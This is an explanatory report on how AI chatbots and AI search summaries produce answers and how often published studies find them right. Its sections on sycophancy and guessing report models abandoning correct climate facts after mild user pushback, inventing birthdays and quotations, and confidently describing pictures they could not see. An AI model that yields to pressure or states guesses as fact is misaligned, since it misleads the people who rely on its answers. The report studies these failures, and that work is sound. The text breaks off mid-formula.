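# How far to trust AI chatbots as sources of information, and how training data and retrieval bias their answers

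## How does a chatbot answer a factual question?

A chatbot is a conversational product that runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google and Claude from Anthropic. People use them to draft letters, write code and answer factual questions they once would have looked up in an encyclopedia or a search engine. People who never open a chatbot now read text from language models too, because Google shows AI Overviews, short answers that a model writes, above many search results. Google reported in 2025 that more than 2 billion people see these overviews (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026).

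How far to trust a chatbot's answer depends partly on how the chatbot produced it. A question whose answer has recently changed shows this process well. Suppose a British woman born on Christmas Day 1960 asks whether the state pension age, when the government starts paying her pension, has changed. Lanyon explains in *The state pension age is about to rise*, a guide from the consumer organisation Which?, that the age is rising from 66 to 67 between April 2026 and April 2028, one month at a time for people born between 6 April 1960 and 5 March 1961. The timetable in CSPA's *The quiet state pension age change*, an article from an association of retired civil servants, puts her pension age at 66 years and nine months, which she reaches in September 2027. If a chatbot answers "66" and she plans around it, she would stop work nine months before her pension starts.

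### What training leaves in the model

Most of the process happens before the user types anything, when the model learns from a body of text called training data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of this data: openly accessible web pages, material from partner companies, and material that users, human trainers and researchers supply. OpenAI filters out spam, hate speech and some other categories, and increasingly adds text that its own models generate.

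In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next word in a piece of text. Software compares the prediction with the real word and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the real word more probable next time. OpenAI gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's predictions are close to random at first, but after training on a vast number of sentences, it tends to predict "right", "around" or "back". The same process stores facts in the weights, since the model predicts better if it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

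OpenAI says that a model's weights hold patterns and no copies of the training text. But it also removes duplicate documents to reduce the risk that a model repeats its training data, so the line between a pattern and a copy is probably less clear than OpenAI suggests. Either way, the weights are not a set of documents that the model can look things up in. The information a model can produce from its weights alone is its *model memory*. This information can be outdated or skewed because the weights reflect what people wrote most often, which for pensions means years of pages giving the age as 66.

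A chatbot's memory also stops at a date, called the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, therefore included the fact that Donald Trump was the US president. The software developer Willison (2026) writes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the model would otherwise deny this, because its memory ended too early and contained a lot about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the line for the next version, whose reliable memory ran to January 2026.

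After pre-training alone, a model tends to continue a prompt instead of responding to it. OpenAI (2023) described giving such a model the words "write a story about a princess" and getting back only a continuation of the sentence, "about a princess who loves horses". A second stage, post-training, trains the model to respond to prompts. People write sample answers and rate the model's answers, and further training adjusts the model's weights towards the answers raters preferred. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI uses it to make models follow instructions and to reduce false statements, but raters can reward only the accuracy they can recognise, so a fluent and confident "66" may score well with someone who has not heard about the change.

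### Whether to search, and for what

The company's software puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see, in front of the question. The model then generates its reply one word at a time. When several next words are plausible, it chooses among them partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

If the product has web search, the model's first output may be a request to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for software developers, describes when Claude is meant to do this. Claude searches for recent events, current prices, and facts about people or organisations that might have changed. It answers directly when the question draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts, mathematics and basic science. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* is less specific. It says ChatGPT may search automatically when a question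 would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on themselves. A pension age is hard to place in either of Anthropic's categories. It went unchanged for years and looks like an established fact, so the model can skip the search when its memory is out of date.

When search is off, the main protection is an instruction to the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026) gives June 2026 as the end of that model's reliable knowledge. It tells Claude to answer questions about current matters with its latest information, note that this may be outdated and point the user to web search. It also tells Claude to admit when it has no real basis for a name or a figure instead of guessing. Declining to answer, or answering "I don't know", is called *abstention*. Anthropic publishes this prompt for some chats without web search but does not publish the versions for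 chats with search, according to its *System prompts*. An instruction makes a behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and models still guess, largely because of what their training rewards.

When the model does search, it rarely uses the user's own words as the query. OpenAI gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after processing the results, send a narrower query about one drug at a conference. Google uses a "query fan-out", in which the model issues several related queries at once. Its examples for a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Anthropic expects one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison.

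When ChatGPT rewrites a question as a search query, it can add the user's rough location, which it infers from their internet address, and details from saved memories of earlier chats. If a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, it searches for vegan ones. But a woman who asks the pension question while on holiday in Spain could trigger a search about Spanish pensions. If the query omits her date of birth, the search will return the general rule rather than how it applies to her.

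The phrasing of a question can also affect the answer. Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) says that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may produce different answers. It adds that this also happens in ordinary search, because search engines are designed to return what the person seems to want.

### From web pages to a cited answer

A search engine then ranks pages for the queries, and the product passes some of them to the model. Google tells website owners that its AI features use the same index and core ranking systems as ordinary Search, and that a page can appear in them only if it is also eligible to appear in Search with a text snippet. OpenAI discloses less, saying that ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors" and that a site must allow OpenAI's crawler in order to appear. Outsiders have to measure which pages are chosen in practice.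 With Anthropic's newer search tool, Claude also writes and runs a small program that removes irrelevant parts of the results before the rest reaches the model.

This process can keep an outdated page and drop a better one. For example, Which?'s *Plans to accelerate state pension age rise shelved for now*, an older article from a respectable publisher, gives the pension age as "currently 66 for both men and women", which was correct when Which? published it. Some topics have little good material to rank. Google calls this a *data void* and has tried to keep AI Overviews from appearing on such searches. A new rumour about the next pension review might be a data void, although pensions in general are not.

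The text of the selected pages goes into the model's context window, the stretch of text from which it predicts the next word. Fetching documents when the user asks a question and adding them to the context window is called *retrieval*. The model still predicts with the same weights, which make "66" a likely answer, but its input now includes a page about the rise to 67, and that usually affects the prediction considerably. Mistakes at this stage tend to come from condensing the source. For example, "The pension age rose to 67 in April 2026" is a short and natural summary of Lanyon's guide, but it is false because the age rises gradually over two years.

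The final step is adding citations. In Google's tool for developers, each citation links a span of characters in the answer to a web address. In Google's sample answer about the Euro 2024 football final, the first 56 characters, which report that Spain beat England 2–1, link to Al Jazeera, and the next sentence, on Spain's record fourth title, links to UEFA. Anthropic's tool also returns up to 150 characters of the cited page, but this snippet may not cover everything in the answer. In Anthropic's sample, the answer gives the date and town of the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth, with a link to Wikipedia. The snippet includes the date but breaks off before any mention of the town, so a reader would have to open the page to confirm the town. A chatbot can also cite a page that does not support the sentence it is attached to, and OpenAI advises users to open the source and check.

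### Three products that look alike

The woman with the pension question could have met three different things, all of which would have given her a paragraph of confident prose.

A chatbot answering from model memory uses only its weights, so it has no information from after its training cutoff and no source page to show the reader. If it gives a reference anyway, it produced that reference by the same word-by-word prediction as the rest of the answer, and the reference may not exist.

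A chatbot with web search can go through all the steps above, but it doesn't have to for every question. In one conversation, it may answer the first question from a search and the next from its training data. Links in the reply and a notice that the product ran a search are the practical signs of a searched answer.

An AI summary is an answer that a model writes and a search engine shows above its ordinary results. Google produces its summaries with a customised Gemini model and its ranking systems. In its 2025 document, Google describes them as different in kind from a chatbot and says they generally avoid the hallucinations of other such products. (A *hallucination* is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, such as an Act of Parliament that never existed.) But Google warns in a public help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, that the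 summaries "can and will make mistakes".

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* that people have to choose to use a chatbot, whereas Google places its AI summary above the results by default. Xu and colleagues add that many readers may not realise a machine wrote the summary. Google has no setting to turn the summary off, but the "Web" filter on the results page shows plain links instead.

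Google is blurring the distinction. Its AI Mode is a chat-style search that divides a question into subtopics and looks up each one, and phone users can go straight to it from an AI Overview. This report therefore uses *AI search tool* for anything that searches the web and writes an answer from what it finds. Grossman and colleagues call these tools "generative search engines".

The older alternative is a list of links. The search engine influences what people read by choosing and ordering the links, since few people look far down, but the reader still picks what to open and whom to believe. If the woman saw Lanyon's guide and the older Which? article side by side, she might notice that they disagree and check the dates to work out which is current. An AI search tool makes that comparison for her, well or badly, and shows her the result. This saves her a few minutes, but she may never learn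 that the sources disagreed.

### What can be right or wrong about an answer

An answer is *accurate* if what it states is true when the question is asked. "The state pension age is 66" was accurate in March 2026 but no longer accurate by May. Longer answers are rarely entirely right or wrong, so researchers such as Xu and colleagues split them into *atomic claims*, the smallest statements they can check separately. "The age is rising from 66 to 67 by 2028 under the Pensions Act 2014" contains at least four: the starting age, the final age, the date and the law.

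*Citation support* is whether the cited page contains what the answer attributes to it. An answer can be accurate without being supported, or supported without being accurate, though people easily confuse the two. Suppose a chatbot correctly gives the woman's pension age as 66 years and nine months, but links to a news story about how much the pension pays that doesn't mention ages. The answer is true but unsupported. If the chatbot instead answers "66" and links to the older Which? article, the answer is supported but false. Someone who checks only whether the link matches the answer would reject the true answer and accept the false one.

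An answer can also mislead even when every sentence is true and properly cited. Say the woman goes on to ask whether raising the pension age is a good idea. Selby (2026), writing for the investment firm AJ Bell in *Under age 66 before 6 April this year?*, notes that mounting costs could force the government to bring forward the next rise, to 68. One cause of those costs is the "triple lock", the rule that increases the pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5%. The personal finance site Money to the Masses points out in *State Pension age is rising* that people with private wealth can retire early regardless, while those on low incomes may have to work for longer than their health allows. An answer that reported the costs accurately but left out this inequality would mislead without containing a factual error. If a product's answers repeatedly favour the same side,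 country or interest, they have a *slant*. Google acknowledges that AI Mode may reproduce such an imbalance when most web content on a topic takes one view.

*Source bias* is a systematic preference in retrieval for some kinds of page over others. A tool that regularly picked investment firms' pages over government pages would have this bias, even on questions where both give the same dates. Source bias can lead to slant, and plausibly would in this example, because firms that sell private pensions have a reason to emphasize the public pension's shortcomings.

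The remaining terms describe the reader. *Trust* is believing that an answer is right, and *reliance* is acting on that answer. The woman may believe the chatbot's "66 years and nine months" but still check it on the government's website before she gives notice at work, so she trusts the answer without relying on it. Her husband may doubt a chatbot's answer about his own pension but enter it on the form anyway because he is short of time.

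*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a person feels 80% sure of each of a hundred answers and about 80 are right, she is well calibrated; if only 60 are right, she is overconfident. Similarly, a model is well calibrated if the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right.

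## How often are the answers right?

In 2025 and 2026, newspapers, broadcasters, charities and companies put thousands of questions to chatbots and AI search tools and graded the answers. Their headline figures varied widely. One test found that Google's AI Overviews answered 91% of short factual questions correctly, while another found a significant problem in 45% of chatbots' answers about the news. Most of the difference comes from what the testers asked and what they counted as a failure. Results also depend on which product was tested and when, because companies replace their models every few months.

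### Short questions with one known answer

The cleanest way to measure accuracy is to ask questions that have a single short answer and count how many an AI product gets right. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a widely used test of this kind, has a little over 4,000 questions, such as when Bob Marley's home became a museum. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that at least one AI model failed each question in an earlier screening, which pushes error rates up. OpenAI intended the test for models without internet access, so a product that can search has an advantage.

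The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that sells software for building and checking AI models, to test Google's AI Overviews with SimpleQA. The newspaper's article, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, covers two rounds of 4,326 searches. The overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

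Oumi automated nearly all of this. Its software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview, converted it to text and downloaded the passages that the overview cited. An OpenAI model, which Oumi calls GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another, then compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim. Both models can make mistakes, so staff checked a small sample by hand. On 25 accurate overviews, they found that HallOumi++ produced no false positives, and false negatives about 3% of the time. That is reassuring, but 25 overviews are weak evidence for a result about thousands.

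The 91% covers only the fact the question asked for. An overview that gives the right year for the museum but the wrong street name still counts as accurate, so the share of overviews with no false statements is probably lower.

Citation support fell as accuracy rose. In October, 37% of the correct answers linked to pages that did not fully support them, and by February this had risen to 56%. Multiplying the accuracy and support rates shows that about 54% of overviews were both accurate and fully supported in October, compared with the 39% that Oumi reports for February. Google's overviews gave fewer wrong answers, but readers who followed the links could have confirmed fewer of the right ones.

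But Oumi fails a whole overview if it contains one unsupported claim, and 67% of individual claims had support. HallOumi++ was also given only the passages that Google's links pointed to, along with each page's title and address, so it would count a fact elsewhere on the page as unsupported. The 56% therefore probably overstates how often someone who read the linked pages in full would fail to confirm a correct answer. Oumi's method is less likely to explain the increase, since it was the same both times, unless Google had changed how it picks the passages it links to.

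The wrong answers had different causes. On the Marley question, the overview gave 1987 as the year the museum opened, but it opened on 11 May 1986. Google had found poor pages: a Facebook post by Marley's daughter with no opening date, a vague travel blog, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. In another case, Google found the right page but the model misreported it. The overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma among its 165 inductees, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

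Google told the Times that the analysis had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions don't resemble what people search for. In reply to the first objection, Oumi cited Google's own version of SimpleQA, which has about a quarter of the questions and uses fact-checked answers. Oumi said Gemini models' scores on that version are within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA scores. Errors in the answer key therefore can't change the 91% by much.

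The complaint about unrepresentative questions is stronger, although it is unclear whether they overstate or understate the error rate for ordinary searches. Ordinary searches are probably easier than questions chosen because a model failed them, but many have no single fixed answer, and some depend on events of the past week. Oumi also calculated that an error rate of roughly one in ten, over more than 5 trillion searches a year, means tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question, so the true number is likely to be much lower, though still very large.

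In Google's own testing, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search. Google says AI Overviews do better because they draw on search results. If the two tests are roughly comparable, retrieval removes about two thirds of the errors on questions of this type.

Oumi has a commercial interest in the result as well. Its write-up advertises the model that did the checking and offers readers free credits, and a high rate of unsupported claims is good publicity for a product that detects them.

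### Questions about the news

The Times article opens with Stephen Punwasi, a Toronto data analyst who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death. A Daily Mail headline about the death appeared directly below it. News questions are harder for a chatbot than SimpleQA questions in some ways, because the facts may be only days old, the sources may disagree and a good reply usually takes several sentences.

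In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a large test of chatbots' answers to news questions. Broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, an AI search tool, and their journalists graded more than 3,000 answers. According to the German broadcaster DW, the journalists assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the chatbot editorialised inappropriately. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

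The headline figure of 45% is the share of answers with a major fault of any kind, though it is easy to misread as the share that were false. A fifth of all answers had a major accuracy problem, and another quarter failed only for other reasons, such as poor sourcing or missing context. These faults matter, particularly to a reader who wants to know who made a claim, but someone who only wanted to know whether a law had passed would usually have got the right answer.

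Grading like this also involves judgement. DW found significant issues in 53% of the answers to its own questions and accuracy problems in 29%, both well above the average. Its questions may have been harder or its journalists stricter. The graders knew the stories well, which makes subtle errors easier to catch. But they work for organisations that compete with chatbots for public attention, and the EBU and BBC devote part of their report to how the assistants treat the broadcasters' own content. The graders therefore have some reason to be especially strict about sourcing.

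Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published the results of a newer test in May 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and xAI's Grok more than 3,100 questions on subjects such as politics, health care and foreign affairs. *Introducing NewsBench* defines an inaccurate answer as one with at least one verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date, number, attribution or policy detail. About 30% of all answers had such an error. For election questions, the figure was nearly 36%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

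Bloomberg Law also reports that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. So the same answers are about 64% right by the narrower standard and 10% right by this broader one. It is reasonable to give the narrower standard more weight, because competent graders are more likely to agree on whether a date is wrong than on whether a paragraph about immigration is biased.

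Error rates varied widely between products. Forum AI found an error in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. Only Gemini's rate was close to the 30% average. Claude had the highest average source quality of the four, so good sources evidently do not guarantee an accurate answer. Forum AI earns its money from evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need evaluating.

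### Why longer answers fail more often

ChatGPT's 9% in Forum AI's test isn't directly comparable to the 9% of SimpleQA questions that AI Overviews got wrong, because Forum AI failed an answer for an error in any of its claims, whereas Oumi checked only one fact in each overview. This difference matters a great deal for long answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong.

If an answer contains *n* atomic claims, each right with probability *p*, and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one error is 1 − *pⁿ*. With ten claims that are each 96.5% reliable, 30% of answers contain an error, the same as Forum AI's average. If each claim were only 91% reliable, 61% would.

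The formula is only a rough guide, because answers vary in length and errors are not independent. A chatbot that mistakes one election for another, for example, will get several details wrong at once. But the formula shows how a chatbot can be right about nearly every individual fact and still produce a flawed answer a third of the time. It also means that a chatbot can improve its score by writing less, so part of the gap between ChatGPT and Claude could come from the length of their answers.

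The error rate that matters to a user depends on how much of the answer they use. It is roughly the rate for a single claim if they need only one date from a long reply, but if they paste the whole reply into a report, it is the share of replies that contain any error.

### Rumours and fake pictures

Fresh rumours are harder still, because no reliable page contradicts them for the first few hours or days. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing chatbots on such claims in February 2026. Shortly before publishing a fact check, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim. They put it to three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok, and asked again after the fact check appeared.

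In the first five months they identified 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane's window as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro described a Corpus Christi procession in Poland as a protest in Southampton. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences.

Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so nobody can turn the 39 into an error rate. The figure also understates how many answers were wrong. It matches the number of entries in Full Fact's published list, 33 from before publication and six from after, and a single entry can cover several models. For instance, one entry covers three Gemini models and ChatGPT, which all said a video of a 2025 march showed one in 2026. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 earlier entries and ChatGPT in nine.

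Both Google and OpenAI objected to the method. Full Fact had used the companies' channels for software developers, which OpenAI said differed from the ordinary ChatGPT experience. OpenAI also noted that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. That is a serious limitation, since a model may be unable to see a picture behind a link. But the models should then have declined to answer instead of describing the picture with confidence.

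Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, which is true of two of the three, and that its product consistently debunked the claims when it retested them on the Gemini website. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks of the claims were already online. Full Fact's second round had shown that this makes the task easier. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right after publication, and Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected other errors. Google's retest is therefore weak evidence of how its product would have answered on the first day.

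The trial used claims that professional fact checkers thought worth debunking, which are a small and difficult part of what people ask about. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, reports that leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier.

### Questions about rules and public services

Most questions that affect people's own lives are about routine matters such as benefits, taxes, visas or, as with the woman planning her retirement, the pension age. These questions usually have an official answer, but it often depends on the person's circumstances.

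The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation that promotes open data, built a test called CitizenQuery-UK. It contains more than 22,000 pairs of questions and answers that software generated from the UK government's website, gov.uk. The researchers ran 11 models on the test and measured how accurate their answers were, how often each model declined to answer and how long its answers were.

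Their main finding was that the quality of the answers varied widely. Models gave many good answers along with a "long tail" of bad ones, which makes them hard to rely on. They also rarely admitted that they did not know. The answers tended to be long, but asking for brevity may not help, because shorter answers sometimes contained more mistakes. A short answer has fewer claims that can be wrong, as in the arithmetic above, but cutting the length can also make the remaining claims less reliable.

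The Open Data Institute found that smaller models often did about as well as large commercial ones such as ChatGPT 4.1, at a lower cost. ChatGPT 4.1 is now old, and the result may not hold for its successors.

The institute's answer key is unusually reliable because Gov.uk is the authority on most of these rules. But software generated the questions from official pages, so they probably contain the details needed to answer them. Real people leave out their date of birth, use the wrong name for a benefit or ask about two things at once. Results on CitizenQuery-UK are therefore likely to overstate somewhat how well the models answer real questions. The institute has also long argued for open data, and its recommendations, which include making government sources easier for AI to use, fit that position.

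Full Fact's benchmark of October 2026, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, took nearly the opposite approach, with few questions and many repetitions. The charity asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, which would come to about 1,500 answers per chatbot. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the answers by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on democratic questions.

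The charity describes the results as mixed and does not give a single overall rate. The chatbots answered many questions reliably and accurately. None of them repeated the main false claim behind the more sensitive questions, a much better result than in the trial with fresh rumours. The difference makes sense if chatbots do well on false claims that others have already debunked.

The chatbots tended to fail by presenting outdated policies or figures as current, as an answer of "66" to the pension question would. Several also gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones. For example, an answer that gave England's prescription charge as the UK charge would be wrong for the other three nations, where prescriptions are free. It would still be accurate for most of the population, and a reader in Cardiff would have no obvious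 reason to doubt it.

Twenty-two questions are too few to give an error rate for civic questions in general, and Full Fact picked them itself. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to publish the full results, which would let others check its grading. It also argues that the industry needs independent auditors, a role it would like to fill, and that chatbots can't replace fact checkers.

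### From textbook facts to judgement

These tests used different products, subjects and graders, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the question. *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a study of climate information by UNESCO and University College London (UCL), comes closer because it kept to one subject and varied the task. It tested up to 33 models, and UNESCO presented it at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026.

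*AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the best models answered between 88% and 96% of textbook-style questions correctly. When the researchers gave models a piece of evidence and asked whether it supported or contradicted a scientific claim, the strongest scored 71% to 77%. On questions about how two climate policies interact, the models averaged 33.8%.

That last figure comes from questions about whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. With three options, random guessing would score 33.3%. The researchers checked 656 policy questions against En-ROADS, a simulator that estimates how policies change emissions and warming (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*). The models did relatively well on questions about a single policy (Das, 2026, *AI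 models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*). They had apparently learned what a carbon tax does, but could not work out how much of its effect remains once a government also subsidises renewables.

The decline is a little less steep than it looks, because the first two ranges cover only the best models, while 33.8% is an average over all of them. A simulator's answer key is also more open to dispute than a textbook. But neither point can explain a drop all the way to the level of chance. Readers also can't see the drop in the models' prose. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) notes that climate scientists judged the models' open-ended explanations comparable to PhD-level work.

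The language of the question also mattered. The researchers tested five models in 13 languages. Accuracy averaged 88.6% in English and was similar in Spanish, French and Portuguese, but fell to 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. Questions in Swahili got wrong answers about 22% of the time, nearly twice the 11% rate in English. Most of the other tests used English, so their results may overstate accuracy for much of the world.

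### Asking the same question again

Two chatbots can have the same accuracy rate but make errors in different ways. One might answer 90% of questions correctly every time and the remaining 10% wrong every time, while the other has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. Repeating a question would expose many of the second chatbot's errors, because its answers would vary, but none of the first's.

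Chatbots and AI summaries make some errors that vary between attempts and some that are stable. The model picks its words partly at random, and search results change from hour to hour. According to the Miami Herald article, Google can return an accurate overview and an inaccurate one to the same query seconds apart. Full Fact's daily questions provide better evidence of how common this is. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. That suggests most questions in its set got materially the same answer from day to day, and that many errors were stable.

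Users can't easily notice an error that a chatbot makes consistently. If a chatbot gives a rule that has since changed, it will probably give the same outdated rule when asked again, and a user who asks twice may become more confident in the wrong answer.

A chatbot can also replace one error with another when new information becomes available. When Full Fact asked Grok whether the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK, it correctly answered no but attributed an invented quotation to Mamdani. After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the quotation but wrongly claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

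### Disagreeing with the answer

Models tend to adopt a user's opinion at the expense of accuracy, including when the user objects to an answer. Researchers call this sycophancy.

UNESCO and UCL researchers challenged 15 models on answers they had got right, starting with simple disagreement, then claiming expertise, and finally presenting fabricated evidence. Global Issues reports that every model eventually gave up correct answers, and that some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

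Press accounts made this sound both better and worse than it was. According to the UN, all 15 models gave way, and about eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. Kitson reported instead that eight out of ten models changed their responses after mild disagreement or a plausible fabrication. The models kept most of their correct answers, even against invented evidence. They answered about 90% of neutral questions correctly, so a fall of 31 to 35 points would leave them right on 55% to 60%. The worry for users is that a remark such as "I don't think that's right" was usually enough to change the other answers, and a person may say that sincerely, out of surprise.

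*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) helps explain which answers yield to pressure from users. The researchers ran eight models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and two of them again with reasoning at its maximum. They tested each one on the same 200 items under 13 kinds of pressure in four-turn conversations, and two AI judges graded the 103,939 replies. The researchers then built a statistical model to predict when a reply would yield, and removed one factor at a time to see how much McFadden's R² fell. This measure is 0 for a prediction no better than the overall average and approaches 1 for a perfect one. Removing the type of task lowered it by 0.485, and removing the model family lowered it by 0.139. Removing the kind of pressure lowered it by only 0.009, so which kind the user applied made little difference.

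On hard items, models rarely gave up the correct answer when they could solve the problem, and most of the concessions came from models that couldn't solve it reliably. With maximum reasoning, the rates at which both models adopted the user's wrong answers to difficult puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

This seems to conflict with the climate study, where models abandoned textbook facts they had stated correctly. One possible explanation is that a model can answer correctly without being reliable on that fact. If it would have answered correctly only six times in ten, some of its right answers were luck, and a mild objection could easily change its next reply. Another is that a model can work through a puzzle again and confirm its answer, but has no comparable way to rederive the main cause of climate change from memory. Extra reasoning might therefore help less with factual questions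 than it did with puzzles, and fetching a source might help more.

A further reason, according to *SPINE* (2026), a study of long arguments with chatbots, is that developers explicitly train models not to endorse stereotypes but have no equivalent training for holding a correct factual claim against a persistent user. Consistent with this, models were more likely to miss the correct position at the start when the user's question contained a false assumption than when it was unethical. Under sustained pressure, every model gave way more often as the conversation went on. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 gave way least often. The models that resisted best were also more likely to return to the correct position after a partial retreat.

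*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested instructions telling models not to flatter the user, using questions derived from real online searches. The instructions reduced several kinds of shift towards the user's mistaken belief, but they sometimes turned a correct answer into an uncertain one. A test that counts only wrong answers would miss this loss of correct answers.

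### The measurements side by side

The table lists failure rates, so a product that is 91% accurate appears as 9%.

| Study | Questions | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, AI Overviews | 4,326 short questions from SimpleQA | Wrong answer to the question asked | 15% in October 2025, 9% in February 2026 |
| Oumi, correct answers only | The same | Links do not support every claim | 37%, then 56% |
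| EBU and BBC, four chatbots | News, over 3,000 answers | Significant issue on any of five criteria | 45% |
| EBU and BBC, four chatbots | The same | Major accuracy problem | 20% |
| Forum AI, four chatbots | News, over 3,100 questions | At least one factual error | About 30% (from 9% to 43% by product) |
| Bloomberg Law on Forum AI's test | Elections only | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
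| Bloomberg Law on Forum AI's test | Elections only | Failure on accuracy, bias or source selection | 90% |
| Full Fact, trial | New false claims, often with pictures | Major error | 39 errors, number of questions unknown |
| Full Fact, benchmark | 22 civic questions, daily for ten weeks | Weakness on any of five criteria | Mixed, no single rate |
| Open Data Institute, 11 models | Over 22,000 questions on public services | Factual error | Wide variation, no single rate |
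| UNESCO and UCL, in Global Issues | Textbook climate questions | Wrong answer | 4–12% for the best models |
| UNESCO and UCL, in Global Issues | Whether evidence supports a claim | Wrong answer | 23–29% for the strongest models |
| UNESCO and UCL, in Global Issues | How two climate policies interact | Wrong answer | 66% on average, the same as guessing |
| UNESCO and UCL, in Das | Climate facts under repeated challenge | Giving up a correct answer | Accuracy 31–35 points lower |

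## Why do models guess when they do not know?

The models in the Open Data Institute's test rarely admitted that they did not know an answer, and this tendency is easy to reproduce. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama each gave a different title for his doctoral thesis, and none got the title or the year right.

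Kalai and colleagues trace this guessing to two causes. Many facts appear too rarely in training data for a model to learn them, and most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know".

### Facts that follow no pattern

A model that has learned arithmetic can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training data, because addition follows rules. But it can't work out a person's birthday if the date was missing from its training data, because nothing else about the person reveals it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that pre-training leads a model to invent arbitrary facts of this kind at a predictable rate, even if the training data contain no errors.

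Their proof relies on a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once on the list. Turing's estimate gives about a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species not yet on the list, because many one-off sightings suggest that many species remain unseen.

The same reasoning applies to text. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of the birthday statements in similar new text will concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. A pre-trained model imitates text, so it produces statements about such people at about that rate. Each statement needs a date, and with 365 to choose from, the model will nearly always pick a wrong one. The model could in principle reproduce every birthday that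 appears once in the training data. The argument counts those birthdays only to estimate how often the model will produce statements about birthdays missing from it.

Kalai and Vempala considered only a model that produces text without a question. The 2025 paper adds questions and "I don't know" answers, and arrives at this bound:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

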